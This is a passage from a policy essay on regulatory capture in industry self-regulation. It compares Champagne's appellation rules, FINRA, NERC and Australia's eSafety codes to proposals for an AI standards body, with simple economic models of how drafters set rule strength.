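Inspectors could check the first three about as objectively as they check a press log. The other three would be harder to enforce, because the evidence of a breach may exist only inside the company. Heavy penalties for false answers and protection for employees who report them would help.

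A limited version of the capability rule could also be binding. If a tester got a model to do something on an agreed list, such as breaking into a well-defended practice network, the developer would have to hold the model back until it had added the required safeguards. This rule is workable because it relies only on successful demonstrations. INAO can delay sales in a similar way. When a producer has lost a strict appellation for a batch of wine and applies to sell it under a broader one, the batch has to stay off the market until the second check is complete, according to INAO.

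A rule that counts a model as safe if it fails to show a dangerous ability should not be binding yet. An inspector could verify that the model did not show the ability in a test, but not that a better tester would have got the same result.

The fourth premise therefore holds for much of what a developer does, but only partly for what its model can do. An approved standard could make it an offence to skip a test, hide the result or release a model that failed, but the public could not yet assume that a model that passed was safe.

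## Where the drafters' interests depart from the public's

A company can pass inspection under an approved rule while the public remains badly protected, because the rule's drafters wrote it to suit themselves. This is capture, the bending of rules or enforcement towards the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. It doesn't require bribery, since drafters who know their own costs in detail and seldom meet the people they might harm can honestly arrive at a self-serving rule.

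Capture can distort a rulebook in four ways:

- rules that are too weak on harm to outsiders, who are neither producers nor customers
- rules that are too strict on rivals and do little for the public
- risks that the rules leave out altogether
- sound rules that the industry rarely enforces.

Regulatory capture can produce strict rules as well as lenient ones, though critics often equate it with leniency. An authority that guards only against leniency might approve a demanding rule whose main effect is to shut out the drafters' competitors.

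### Why producers police one another

Sharing a name gives Champagne producers a selfish reason to want strict rules. Suppose a grower with 0.01% of the region's sales can save €10,000 by selling poor wine, and the damage to the name costs the region €1 million. The grower's share of the loss is only €100, so the grower profits by cheating. The other producers lose €999,900 between them, so they have good reason to pay for inspectors.

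Kranton (2003) argues in *Competition and the incentive to produce high quality* that industry associations may also be important for sustaining quality elsewhere. She contrasts Europe, where they can limit entry and punish members, with the United States, where they face more suspicion.

A shared reputation protects people only from harms that affect buyers, or that would put buyers off if they found out. This protection is also weaker in AI because developers don't share a name the way Champagne producers do, although a serious accident at one developer would probably lead to new laws for all of them.

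### An invented industry

A simple example shows how strong a safety rule self-interest can lead drafters to choose. Suppose ten equal firms are choosing a rule of strength *s*, with all amounts in millions of euros. The rule costs the firms 10*s*² in total, so each further tightening costs more than the last. It saves them 8*s* by preventing scandals that would hurt them all, and it saves outsiders 12*s*.

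The firms' net gain is 8*s* − 10*s*². It is highest when slightly tightening the rule would save them as much as it costs. This happens when 8 = 20*s*, so they choose a strength of 0.4. If outsiders are counted too, the condition becomes 20 = 20*s*, and the best strength is 1. With no common rule, each firm would bear the whole cost of its own precautions and receive a tenth of the savings, so it would choose 0.04.

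| Who chooses | Strength of the rule | Firms' net gain | Outsiders' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm alone | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The firms together | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Someone who counts everybody | 1 | −2.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 |

Letting this industry draft its own binding rule is much better than leaving each firm to itself. But the firms will choose 0.4, well short of the 1 that the public needs, because going to 1 would leave them 3.6 worse off, while the outsiders would gain 7.2. The gap grows with the outsiders' share of the harm. If the firms saved only 1*s* and the outsiders 19*s*, the firms would choose 0.05, while the best rule would still be 1. The worst AI risks are probably closer to this second case.

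Now suppose the same firms can also require an elaborate certificate that benefits nobody outside the industry. A certificate of strength *t* costs them 10*t*² and keeps out rivals, which is worth 6*t* to them. They set *t* at 0.3, for a net gain of 0.9, whereas the public would want 0. The same drafters are therefore too lax on one requirement and too strict on another.

The drafters could also point to their total compliance bill of 2.5 as proof that they take safety seriously, although 36% of it would pay for the useless certificate. An authority has to examine each rule separately to see this.

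### What the economic models predict

Economists have mostly studied rules that protect customers. Hayne Leland's 1979 paper *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* examined markets in which buyers cannot judge quality. Quality tends to fall in these markets because sellers of good products cannot get a good price for them. A minimum standard can help, but Leland found that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. A high standard keeps out cheaper competitors, which lets the remaining members charge more.

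The result depends on assumptions about costs. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Michael Metzger changed one of these assumptions and refuted some of Leland's other conclusions, including that licensing is always desirable.

Mérel and Sexton (2012), in *Will geographical indications supply excessive quality?*, applied a similar argument to protected place names. In their model, a producers' organisation chooses the quality level that maximises its members' joint profits, and the members then compete with one another at that level. Stricter production rules raise profits because buyers will pay more for a better product, and because higher costs reduce the quantity that members supply, which pushes up the price. Mérel and Sexton show that the organisation in this model always chooses more quality than is best for society.

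A simple example illustrates the size of the effect. Let buyers' willingness to pay for a product of quality *μ* be spread evenly from 0 to *μ*, and let *Q* units cost ½*μ*³*Q*² to make. The combined gains of producers and buyers are largest when *μ* is 1, where half the buyers purchase the product at a price of 0.50. Profits are largest when *μ* is about 1.73, where a quarter of the buyers purchase it at about 1.30. Raising quality from 1 to 1.73 increases profits by 30% and cuts the buyers' gains by 57%.

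Champagne may not fit this model very well. The yearly supply limit already lets the trade restrict its sales directly, and Mérel and Sexton point out that a seller who controls quantity doesn't need to raise costs to restrict supply. Recent changes to the specification, such as wider vine spacing, have also loosened some rules. By contrast, Desquilbet and Monier-Dilhan (2015) find in *Are geographical indications a worthy quality label?* that, in a different model, binding quality rules hurt the producers of a high-quality appellation product.

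Theory predicts that self-regulators will be lenient in enforcing their rules. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), such as FINRA, which decides how often to investigate members for cheating their customers and how heavily to punish them. If the SRO aims to serve its members, it investigates less often than customers would choose. Control of enforcement gives the members much of the power of a monopoly, even though they compete on everything else.

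A government can change this by threatening to enforce the rules itself. DeMarzo and colleagues find that the SRO then enforces more, but only enough to keep the government out. In the invented industry, suppose officials will write a clumsy rule of their own unless the firms' rule has a strength of at least 0.6. The firms still gain 1.2 at that level, so they would adopt 0.6 if the official rule would leave them worse off, but they would have no reason to go to 0.7. The quality of a self-regulated rule therefore depends on how demanding and believable the government's threat is.

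The results of an experiment, *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, matched these predictions for the values its designers chose. But *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) shows that an SRO's investigations can crowd out the penalties that customers would impose by taking their business elsewhere. Outsiders aren't customers and can't impose these penalties, so they depend even more on the government's threat.

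### The harvest workers of 2023

Because the specification rules out harvesting machines, about 120,000 seasonal workers come to Champagne for the harvest each year. The harvest chapter in INAO's June 2026 text of the specification covers grape ripeness, the end of picking and the drainage holes in the crates, but has no rules on the pickers' hours, pay or lodging.

Four grape pickers died during the exceptionally hot 2023 harvest, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *France jails 3 in champagne human trafficking case*. The trade itself counted five deaths. At Nesle-le-Repons, southwest of Reims, inspectors found that a labour contractor called Anavim had housed workers with filthy washrooms, dangerous wiring and mattresses on the floor. Most were undocumented migrants from West Africa, according to Vinetur's *French court upholds prison sentence for Champagne vineyard labor boss* (2026). Most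 had received no wages, according to LDH (2026), a French human rights league that joined the trafficking case.

In July 2025 a criminal court in Châlons-en-Champagne convicted the contractor's director and two recruiters of human trafficking. It sentenced the director to four years in prison, two of them suspended, and ordered the defendants to pay each victim €4,000, as Decanter reported. The court also convicted the vineyard company that had hired the contractor. In early March 2026 an appeal court confirmed that the 53 pickers were victims of trafficking but acquitted the vineyard company.

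The trade union federation CGT called the acquittal scandalous in *Traites des êtres humains dans les vignes Champenoises* (2026) and argued that such contractors exist because growers hire them. The acquittal may have been right, since a grower can hire a contractor without knowing how the workers live. Still, it gives growers little reason to find out.

In a second case, an employer paid Ukrainian pickers at Mourmelon-le-Petit by the amount they picked but declared them as hourly workers, which avoided €206,000 in social contributions, according to CGT Champagne's *Vendanges 2023 à Mourmelon-le-Petit* (2025). In January 2026 a court sentenced the manager to three years in prison, two of them to be served, and fined the company €350,000.

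The trade responded quickly. In October 2023, Comité Champagne's *La filière s'engage pour répondre concrètement aux enjeux de l'emploi des vendangeurs* (2023) called the abuses "incompatible" with the appellation. It promised a guide to lodging and a charter for contractors, and asked the state to make recruitment easier by listing Champagne vineyard work as a shortage occupation. The Comité joined the prosecution, and the appeal court awarded it €5,000 for damage to its reputation.

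If the abuses were incompatible with the appellation, the SGV could have proposed taking the name from producers who benefited from them. The union has since sent INAO proposed changes on herbicides, grape varieties and diseased vines, but the harvest chapter still has no rule about pickers. A producer whose pickers sleep on a dirty floor risks prosecution but doesn't break that chapter, whereas SAS Chopin lost the name for some of its wine because its crates lacked required holes.

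The trade chose guidance instead. Its plan, which began in 2024, gives employers information on matters such as heat, and the prefect runs a daily monitoring group during the harvest. In Maisons de Champagne's *Vendanges 2026 : la Champagne poursuit la mobilisation générale* (2026), Toubart, the SGV's president, said the trade was responsible for reminding people of the instructions, while "each employer is responsible" for applying them. The trade also has an online platform for labour contractors, VitiArgos. CGT Champagne objects that the platform relies mainly on what contractors declare about themselves, with no outside check.

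Concern for its reputation did make the trade act, but only after the abuses became public, and mostly against contractors. David Chatillon, the leader of the houses, complained that "Rogue actors have threatened the image of Champagne", according to *French champagne makers bid to protect seasonal workers from abuse*. The case shows two of the distortions: the specification leaves out a serious risk, and the measures the trade adopted to address it are much weaker than its rules for grapes.

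One reasonable defence of this arrangement is that France's labour law, labour inspectors and criminal courts are better suited to a trafficking case than a wine inspector is. But the state does not always take the workers' side. In July 2024 the government allowed growers to suspend the weekly day of rest during hand harvests, under certain conditions, according to Basta!'s *Des vendanges sous la canicule, marquées par deux décès*. The same article reports that two men died at work in Champagne during the hot 2026 harvest. Their deaths show that the danger remains, though two deaths among so many workers are too few to show whether the trade's plan is failing.

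Who attends INAO's meetings may help explain the gap. Toubart attended a meeting of one of its commissions on 27 March 2025, according to an attendance list (INAO, 2025). The officials came from the agriculture ministry, the anti-fraud service, customs and the farm agency FranceAgriMer, and a representative of the government's commissioner was also there. Nobody on the list represented the labour ministry or the pickers.

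### The dispute over the planting area

A month before that meeting, the SGV had asked INAO to suspend its review of which plots qualify for the Champagne name. INAO launched the review in 2005, and its experts began fieldwork in 2013.

The union's stated reason for the suspension was the planting of vines that are not for champagne. European rules require each wine region to allow some new planting every year, including vines for wine without a protected place name. In Champagne the quota for such vines is 0.1 hectares a year. In the Assemblée nationale's *Appellation d'origine contrôlée Champagne*, a local deputy tells the agriculture minister that growers of these vines face no yield limit and can plant any variety, and that the wine cannot be properly traced. Vinetur's *Champagne Region Faces Regulatory Challenge Over Vineyard Boundaries* reports that about 90% of the SGV's board supported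 the suspension. It was to last until the union had political assurances that this planting would stop.

Over eight years the quota had totalled 0.8 hectares, or about 0.002% of the Champagne vineyard. In Vitisphere's *Champagne does not want to mix appellation and non appellation wines*, Toubart replied that the total was "not what matters", because the threat came from mixing the two kinds of vineyard. His argument has some historical support, since merchants once made fortunes by passing off other wine as champagne. The ministry had refused the union's request for a quota of zero, but the minister told parliament that France was pressing in Brussels for a ban.

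Existing growers also had a large financial interest in delay. Land in the appellation costs more than €1 million a hectare on average, and some in the trade would prefer the review to fail because scarcity is easier to manage, according to Vitisphere's *The new Champagne appellation area due to be revealed in 2026*. If new plots lowered the value of the existing 34,200 hectares by 1%, their owners would lose over €340 million. CNAOC, the federation of French appellation winegrowers, warned in *Système de régulation des plantations après 2030* (2020) that planters could add hundreds or thousands of hectares after the review if Europe's planting controls lapsed.

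Either motive would have led to the same request, so the outcome is better evidence of which mattered more. INAO kept the existing boundary in October 2026, and the reported reasons were opposition from established growers and an uncertain market. Neither has much to do with a few unregulated vines. The concern about mixing was probably sincere, but the commercial interest seems to have mattered at least as much.

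The owners of land that might have qualified lost the chance to plant it for champagne. They are rivals of the growers who already have the name, and the body that asked for the delay represents those growers. The deputy who raised the matter even suggested letting producers' bodies themselves set the quota for other vines at zero, which would let established growers stop their neighbours from planting vines that make no claim to the Champagne name.

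### What developers know and officials do not

The gap in knowledge between the drafters and the state is wider in AI than in wine. Many members of INAO's committee have grown grapes, but few officials have trained a frontier model. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) lists what a regulator would need to understand: training data, training techniques, safety evaluations and capability assessments. Companies keep much of this secret, and some of it exists only in their staff's working experience. Government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people who could interpret it.

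The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation shows how difficult staffing can be. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had already replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026). Hiring from the industry may bring the industry's point of view into government, but a government that refuses to do it will have trouble finding people who understand the models.

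The first premise, that the industry knows what a workable rule needs, therefore seems sound, but developers can choose which parts of their knowledge to share. In the invented industry, suppose an honest authority knows the benefits of the safety rule but has to ask the firms what it costs. If they report 25*s*² instead of the true 10*s*², the authority will balance a marginal benefit of 20 against a marginal cost of 50*s* and set the strength at 0.4, which is exactly what the firms wanted. By overstating their costs 2.5-fold, they have captured the authority without influencing its aims.

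AI developers could do something similar without lying, by stressing the delay a test would cause or recommending tests their models already pass. An authority can partly protect itself by questioning rival companies separately, demanding the raw data and speaking to employees in private. It could also help design trials of a proposed rule, as INAO does for new grape varieties, or have independent experts write the draft, as the AI Office did for the European code of practice.

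### Who decides what counts as frontier

Every proposal must define the models or companies it covers, and this definition works much like the boundary around the Champagne vineyard. A grower nearly always wants to be inside the boundary because the name is valuable. But a developer may prefer to be outside a threshold that brings only duties, and inside one that brings permission to sell.

Hassabis would leave the definition of frontier AI to his industry-funded standards body, so the developers who fund it might be able to influence what the definition covers. They could press for a definition that excludes their own cheaper models, or one broad enough to burden a smaller rival. Thomas would have Congress set the membership criteria, which could include computing power, revenue and research spending. This is safer because developers would find it harder to change a statute than a benchmark,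 but the criteria would also go out of date sooner.

Thomas thinks there is little danger of large AI companies using rules to entrench themselves. Training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance would hardly matter to anybody able to enter the market. Potential entrants could also object to an unfair rule during public comment, and the supervising agency could reject it.

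The point about cost is convincing for ordinary paperwork, since a $20 million audit, for example, would add only 1% to the cost of a $2 billion training run. It is much less convincing for a rule that forbids a rival's way of doing business. If developers had to be able to withdraw any model after release, a company that runs its models on its own servers could comply at little cost, but a company that publishes its weights could not comply. Such a rule might be justified for very dangerous models, since nobody can recall published weights. But the companies drafting the rule would be those with the most to gain from it, so the authority should ask somebody else for evidence of the danger.

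### The harms that proposals leave out

Thomas's SRO would deal with catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, advanced cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and threats from AI acting autonomously. It would not address job losses or copyright. Google's proposed regulator, the FARO, would similarly handle serious risks to national security and public safety, while existing laws, updated where necessary, would cover ordinary chatbots and automated decisions.

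The media scholar Gregory Gondwe objects that this division lets a company with a large stake in the outcome decide which harms deserve special attention (*Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, 2026). He gives the example of a local newsroom that loses readers and advertising because chatbots summarise its reporting, although no single summary clearly copies an article. Existing law focuses on specific acts and identifiable victims, so it may miss harms that build up this way.

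He also worries about people abroad. Google has suggested that other countries could accept models that the FARO has approved. The FARO's standards might then apply in countries whose concerns, such as failures in local languages, the drafters had not taken into account.

A narrow remit isn't necessarily a sign of capture. A body that is good at testing whether a model can help to make a weapon has no particular skill in copyright. AI developers would also be about the worst people to write a rule on paying writers for training data, so it makes sense to keep that subject away from them. The pickers in Champagne at least had labour inspectors and courts to turn to when the specification did not protect them.

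The omission becomes much more serious if the law that creates the SRO also prevents anyone else from acting. Thomas presents the SRO as a political bargain: the industry gets uniform rules, and people who want federal law to override state AI laws get a way to win support. If Congress overrode state AI laws on every subject but let the SRO regulate only catastrophic risks, workers and writers could lose protections and get nothing in exchange. Congress could avoid this by overriding state law only on the subjects the SRO regulates.

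Developers may also define even catastrophic safety in a way that favours a quick release. Google wants the FARO to balance safety with innovation and "speed to market in a global race". Gondwe points out that a regulator with that instruction might treat a delay as harm to the country. In the example of the invented industry, the instruction would count the firms' costs twice, the second time as costs to the public.

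### A drafting body with nobody on the other side

In Champagne, the growers sell grapes and the houses buy them, so each side has a reason to doubt the other's claims. The AI proposals mostly lack this check. If growers claim that a picking rule would ruin them, the houses can tell whether that is plausible because they also own some vines. If the houses want looser pressing rules, growers who press their own grapes know how that would affect the juice. The check works best inside the Comité Champagne, where the two sides have equal power. It is weaker for the specification, since only the SGV can propose changes to it.

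This balance does not protect people who are not represented. Growers and houses disagree about the price of grapes, but both save money when harvest labour is cheap, and many on both sides benefit when land is scarce. After the 2023 harvest, their two leaders took much the same position.

AI developers compete fiercely, but as sellers they share some interests. Competition does provide some information, since a company with excellent security will gladly explain why a rival's objections to a security rule are exaggerated, but only if the rule hurts the rival more. When a rule would place a similar burden on every developer, such as a long wait before release, none of them has a reason to contradict the others.

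Congress or the approving body could bring in a partner whose interests oppose the firms', such as the banks in the administration's July plan, or insurers, which may have to pay for the damage. If banks in the invented industry bore half of the outsiders' losses, and the drafting body gave the banks' interests the same weight as the firms', it would choose a strength of 0.7 instead of 0.4. This is a substantial improvement, but the drafting body would still give no weight to the interests of the remaining outsiders.

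Future victims of an engineered epidemic cannot send representatives to the body that drafts safety standards. Thomas would give each developer a board seat and add independent directors approved by the supervising agency. Gondwe would go further and require that most directors represent the public, and that funding be guaranteed by law and administered by someone other than the developers. For appellations, Mérel and Sexton similarly suggest putting consumer representatives or officials on the committees that write the rules, as well as on those that approve them.

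A public majority seems the better choice for AI, because there may be only about a dozen members, who could easily agree among themselves. But even with a majority, the public directors could still set the rule at 0.4 if the developers were their only source for what a stronger rule would cost. The directors would need their own technical staff and a legal right to see the companies' data.

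## What powers the approving body needs: finance, electricity and online safety

Public directors might strengthen an industry body's drafts, but some drafts will still be too weak. The outcome then depends on the approving body's legal powers. INAO can refuse a draft from Champagne's growers, but it cannot rewrite one or start one itself. The regulators of American stockbrokers, American power companies and Australian internet services have stronger powers, so their experience better shows whether the state can refuse a draft and obtain a better one.

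### Four powers

An approving body can have up to four powers over an industry's rules:

- to approve a draft, so that it binds nobody until the authority consents
- to send a draft back for the industry to redo
- to amend a draft by changing the words itself
- to write the rule when the industry fails to produce an acceptable one.

The power to approve is weak if a draft takes effect when the authority misses a deadline, because a busy authority will let through rules it has hardly read. The power to send a draft back works well when the industry wants the new rule, but an industry that prefers the old rule can take its time over the redraft. The power to amend is useful when a draft is mostly sound and has one bad clause. If the authority can write the rule itself, the industry gains nothing by delaying, but this only works if the authority has staff who can write a good rule.

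### Stockbrokers: the SEC and FINRA

FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers, has more than 3,200 member firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion piece that favours a similar body for AI. FINRA must file each proposed rule with the SEC, the government agency that supervises it. The SEC publishes the rule for comment and, under the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, normally has 45 days to approve it, reject it or open proceedings. If the SEC opens proceedings and extends them, it has up to 240 days from publication to decide.

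If the SEC misses the deadline, the law treats the rule as approved. Some changes, such as new fees and interpretations of existing rules, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. The SEC has many rule changes to review. *The stock exchange rulemaking firehose* (Tierney, 2023) examined about 33,000 SEC filings in the government's official journal and found that the SEC had made the vast majority on behalf of SROs such as FINRA.

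The SEC makes up for its weak control over approvals with its other powers. It can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules, cancel penalties that FINRA imposes, and suspend or revoke FINRA's registration. It can also write rules for brokers itself, as it did in 2019 when it required them to act in retail customers' best interest, a somewhat stricter standard than FINRA's existing rule on suitable advice.

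The SEC gained some of these powers over time. Congress expected stock exchanges to govern themselves when it passed the Securities Exchange Act in 1934, and an early SEC chairman, William O. Douglas, spoke of keeping "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, describes how the government's role grew as the exchanges' failings became clear. One of the clearest was price-fixing by members of the New York Stock Exchange, who charged fixed commissions until the SEC ended the practice in May 1975. The next month, Congress made many more exchange rules and penalties subject to SEC approval or review, and gave the SEC more power to change the rules.

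The SEC's power to amend exchanges' rules has limits. In 1988 the SEC used it to stop exchanges from listing companies that reduced their existing shareholders' voting rights. The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990) because it regulated company governance, which was outside the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act. A law on AI would therefore need to list the subjects on which the supervisor could change a rule.

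FINRA's rule on brokerages with a long record of misconduct gives an idea of how long rulemaking takes. FINRA asked for comments on a draft in May 2019 and filed the rule about 18 months later, in November 2020. The SEC took about half as long to decide. It published the rule on 4 December and approved it on 30 July 2021, two days before the 240-day limit. Since January 2022, FINRA has been able to make the riskiest firms set money aside in an account they cannot freely draw on.

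FINRA punishes individuals much more often than it expels firms. In 2020 it began 808 disciplinary cases, imposed $57 million in fines and barred 246 people from the industry, but it expelled only two firms.

Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), had the kind of serious failure that critics expect from an SRO. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Avoiding odd eighths kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, which cost customers money. The dealers had great influence over the NASD. In 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to enforce its rules and made it spend $100 million over five years on better supervision.

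The SEC could punish the NASD because it had power over the organisation as well as its rules. But such powers have little effect if regulators don't use them. A review for FINRA found that at least five sources had given credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford between 2003 and 2005. SEC examiners had suspected since 1997 that he was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays old investors with new investors' money, but the $7 billion fraud lasted until 2009.

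### The critics of self-regulation and the defenders' reply

In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, Steele (2026), a former Treasury official, accepts that an SRO could be a piece of AI regulation "but never the entire thing". Writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele worries that Congress could lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The institute's president, Wilkins (2026), is more hostile. In *Fear Itself*, Wilkins accuses AI companies of warning about their own technology while asking for more room to regulate themselves, and wants workers and civil society to have a say.

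The financial crisis of 2008 gives the critics a strong example. From 2004 the SEC supervised the largest investment banks under a voluntary programme. Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008 and Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme that month and concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work". But FINRA's rules are compulsory, so the example is better evidence against the voluntary Joint Commitment of September 2026 than against an SRO created by law.

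Defenders reply that the government can't do the work alone. In *Keynote Remarks At FINRA 2026 Annual Conference*, Selig (2026), who chairs the federal agency that regulates futures trading, argues that markets are too complex and fast-moving for agencies to oversee without SROs. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an agency an SRO's advantages, including industry funding and high salaries. But good AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year, and Congress does not write laws that let civil servants earn that much.

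Thomas also argues that an SRO would be more independent of the president than an independent agency is. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but could not dismiss an SRO's board. The SRO would be less independent if the president's appointees could rewrite its rules whenever they liked, so Thomas would require them to give reasons and consult the public, and would let courts review disputes.

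Steele and Thomas disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Steele would allow an SRO alongside other regulation, and Thomas wants a supervisor with wide powers over the SRO. The practical danger is that Congress creates the SRO but never adds the other regulation or the supervisor.

### Power companies: FERC and NERC

Reliability standards for American power companies were still voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut off power to more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada. Investigators found that companies had broken the standards and that this had contributed directly to the blackout (First and Faugust, 2025, *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*). Two years later Congress made the standards compulsory. The industry drafts them through the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), and the Federal Energy Regulatory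 Commission (FERC) approves them.

FERC can approve a standard or send it back, but cannot write or amend the text. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, as printed in the U.S. Code (2014), also lets FERC order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter. NERC must then address the problem, but can choose how. With such a power, INAO could have told Champagne's growers to propose a rule on harvest workers' lodging.

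FERC has often used its power to order changes. It approved 83 of the first 107 standards that NERC submitted, and at the same time ordered changes to 56 of those 83. Power companies therefore had to follow the existing text while NERC improved it, so FERC did not have to choose between a weak rule and no rule. By March 2016 FERC had issued 819 such directions. According to First and Faugust, both FERC lawyers, it has sent back only three proposed standards.

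NERC was slow to respond. It had expected to write most standards within 12 months but took 21.7 on average. A standard also needed a two-thirds majority in an industry ballot, so the companies subject to it could vote down what FERC had ordered. In March 2010 FERC told NERC to change its procedures. The industry protested that FERC was trying to dictate the content of standards. A former FERC general counsel, in *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC*, treats the dispute as one over confidence in the self-regulatory model itself.

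The outcome was a sensible compromise. If the normal process fails, NERC's board can now hold a technical conference and a new ballot that needs only 60% to pass, or have NERC's managers draft the standard. NERC can therefore bypass its members, though FERC still cannot write the text. Thomas objects that FERC cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response. That seems slightly too harsh, since FERC did force this change, but only after more than three years of delays.

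### The substation attack

On 16 April 2013 gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and damaged 17 transformers. According to the law firm Van Ness Feldman, the attack got little public attention until February 2014, when FERC's former chairman discussed it in press interviews and several senators took it up. On 7 March 2014 FERC ordered NERC to produce a physical security standard within 90 days (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Directs NERC to Develop Reliability Standards to Address Physical Security*, 2014).

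NERC filed the standard on 23 May, after only 77 days. It required companies to identify their most critical substations, assess the threats to them, carry out a security plan and have outside reviewers check the work. FERC published its proposed decision in July and received 33 sets of initial comments (FERC, 2015). It approved the standard on 20 November in *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014).

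The draft standard covered substations whose loss could cause "widespread instability". FERC objected to the word "widespread" because a company might have avoided the rule by arguing that the instability would not be widespread enough. FERC lacked the SEC's power to make such a change itself, so it approved the standard and ordered NERC to remove the word or deal with the concern another way. NERC's board adopted a new version on 7 May 2015, and the standard took effect that October.

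FERC dropped a proposal to let government authorities add substations to a company's list of critical ones or remove them, and relied instead on its power to audit companies, according to the law firm Balch & Bingham. An AI authority would similarly have to choose whether to let developers decide which of their models need the strictest tests.

The standard had a narrow scope. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers. FERC asked NERC whether the standard should cover more sites, and NERC advised against widening it. That may be right for a standard meant to prevent cascading blackouts, but it leaves out substations that are critical only to the towns they serve.

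### NERC's record

Penalties can be large. The utility Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million after a 2008 blackout, and in 2019 NERC fined a company $10 million for 127 breaches of cybersecurity standards. The results are encouraging. Trees touching power lines helped cause the 2003 blackout, and no tree-related outage has since cascaded across the grid. First and Faugust acknowledge that this could be due to the compulsory standards or to "sheer luck".

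NERC's worst failure concerned cold weather. Freezing temperatures shut down power plants across Texas and its neighbours in February 2011, and staff of FERC and NERC recommended better preparation for winter. NERC published voluntary guidance. Ten years later another freeze left more than 4.5 million people in Texas without power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. FERC approved compulsory cold-weather standards that August, and they took effect in April 2023. FERC had the legal power to order a standard at any time after 2011, but it used that power quickly only when senators and newspapers were paying attention, as they were after Metcalf.

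### Australian internet companies: the eSafety Commissioner

Australia's Online Safety Act of 2021 lets industry associations draft codes on illegal and harmful material. The eSafety Commissioner, an independent official, registers a code if it provides "appropriate community safeguards", and the code then binds every company in that part of the industry. If the Commissioner refuses a draft, she can write a compulsory standard in its place, a power that INAO and FERC both lack.

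In April 2022 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, asked the industry for codes covering the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorism. The associations sent drafts in November. She told them the drafts were too weak, and they submitted final versions at the end of March 2023. In June she accepted five, including those for social media and app stores. She rejected two, one for messaging and email and the other for websites and file storage, because they did not commit companies firmly enough to detecting known images of child abuse.

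She held back the code for search engines because companies had begun adding generative AI to their search engines and the draft did not cover it. An industry body revised the code to cover these new products by September, within about three months.

Inman Grant published drafts of the two replacement standards in November 2023. Technology companies and privacy groups objected that the rules could force messaging services to weaken their encryption. The final standards, completed in June 2024, stated that companies did not have to weaken encryption. They took effect on 22 December 2024, a year after the first five codes, so the messaging and storage services whose draft codes had been too weak had an extra year without a binding rule.

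A state authority can also get a rule wrong, and the encryption dispute shows that rules written by officials need public comment as much as rules written by companies. Still, the industry did not avoid regulation by submitting a poor draft. The standards also apply to some AI companies, because they cover certain image generators and websites that distribute AI models.

The enforcement record is short. In September 2025 the Commissioner formally warned a British company whose AI tools produced fake nude images from photographs and attracted about 100,000 Australian visits a month. The company withdrew from Australia in November. Hugging Face, a large website for sharing AI models, changed its terms after the Commissioner raised concerns about models people were using to create abuse images. The Commissioner achieved these useful results with warnings alone, though a larger maximum penalty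 may have helped. Parliament had raised it from A$782,500 to A$49.5 million in late 2024.

The Commissioner's power to write a standard probably also affected the next set of codes, which deal with children's access to pornography and other harmful material. In June 2025 she accepted three, asked for stronger commitments in the rest, including on AI companion chatbots, and warned that she would otherwise write standards herself. She registered the remaining six in September, and they took effect on 9 March 2026. The companies might have improved their drafts anyway, but they had recently seen her replace two weak drafts with her own standards.

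### Which powers matter most

The table compares the four authorities.

| Authority | Approve | Send back | Amend | Write the rule itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INAO | Yes, with ministers | Yes | No | No |
| SEC | Yes, but silence counts as approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FERC | Yes | Yes, and can order a new draft | No | No |
| eSafety Commissioner | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The power to write the rule seems the most valuable, because the industry cannot then avoid a rule by stalling. The power to order a draft is nearly as useful, since without it the authority can only react to what the industry chooses to propose. The power to amend a draft matters less in practice. The SEC rarely uses it, according to Thomas, and FERC got the word "widespread" removed from NERC's standard without it, though nearly a year after NERC filed the draft.

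Thomas would combine the American powers. The supervisor could ask the SRO for an AI rule on a given topic by a legal deadline and impose its own if the SRO's answer was inadequate. This is close to the Australian system, which Thomas does not discuss, and the Australian record gives some reason to think the proposal would work. But the Commissioner's office had to understand the established technique companies use to detect known images. An AI supervisor might have to write a test for an ability that nobody yet knows how to measure, and developers would soon notice if it could not.

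### Private rules and the US Constitution

In the United States, the supervisor's powers also affect whether the scheme is legal. The private nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress can let private parties make binding rules. Two Supreme Court cases about coal set out the basic position.

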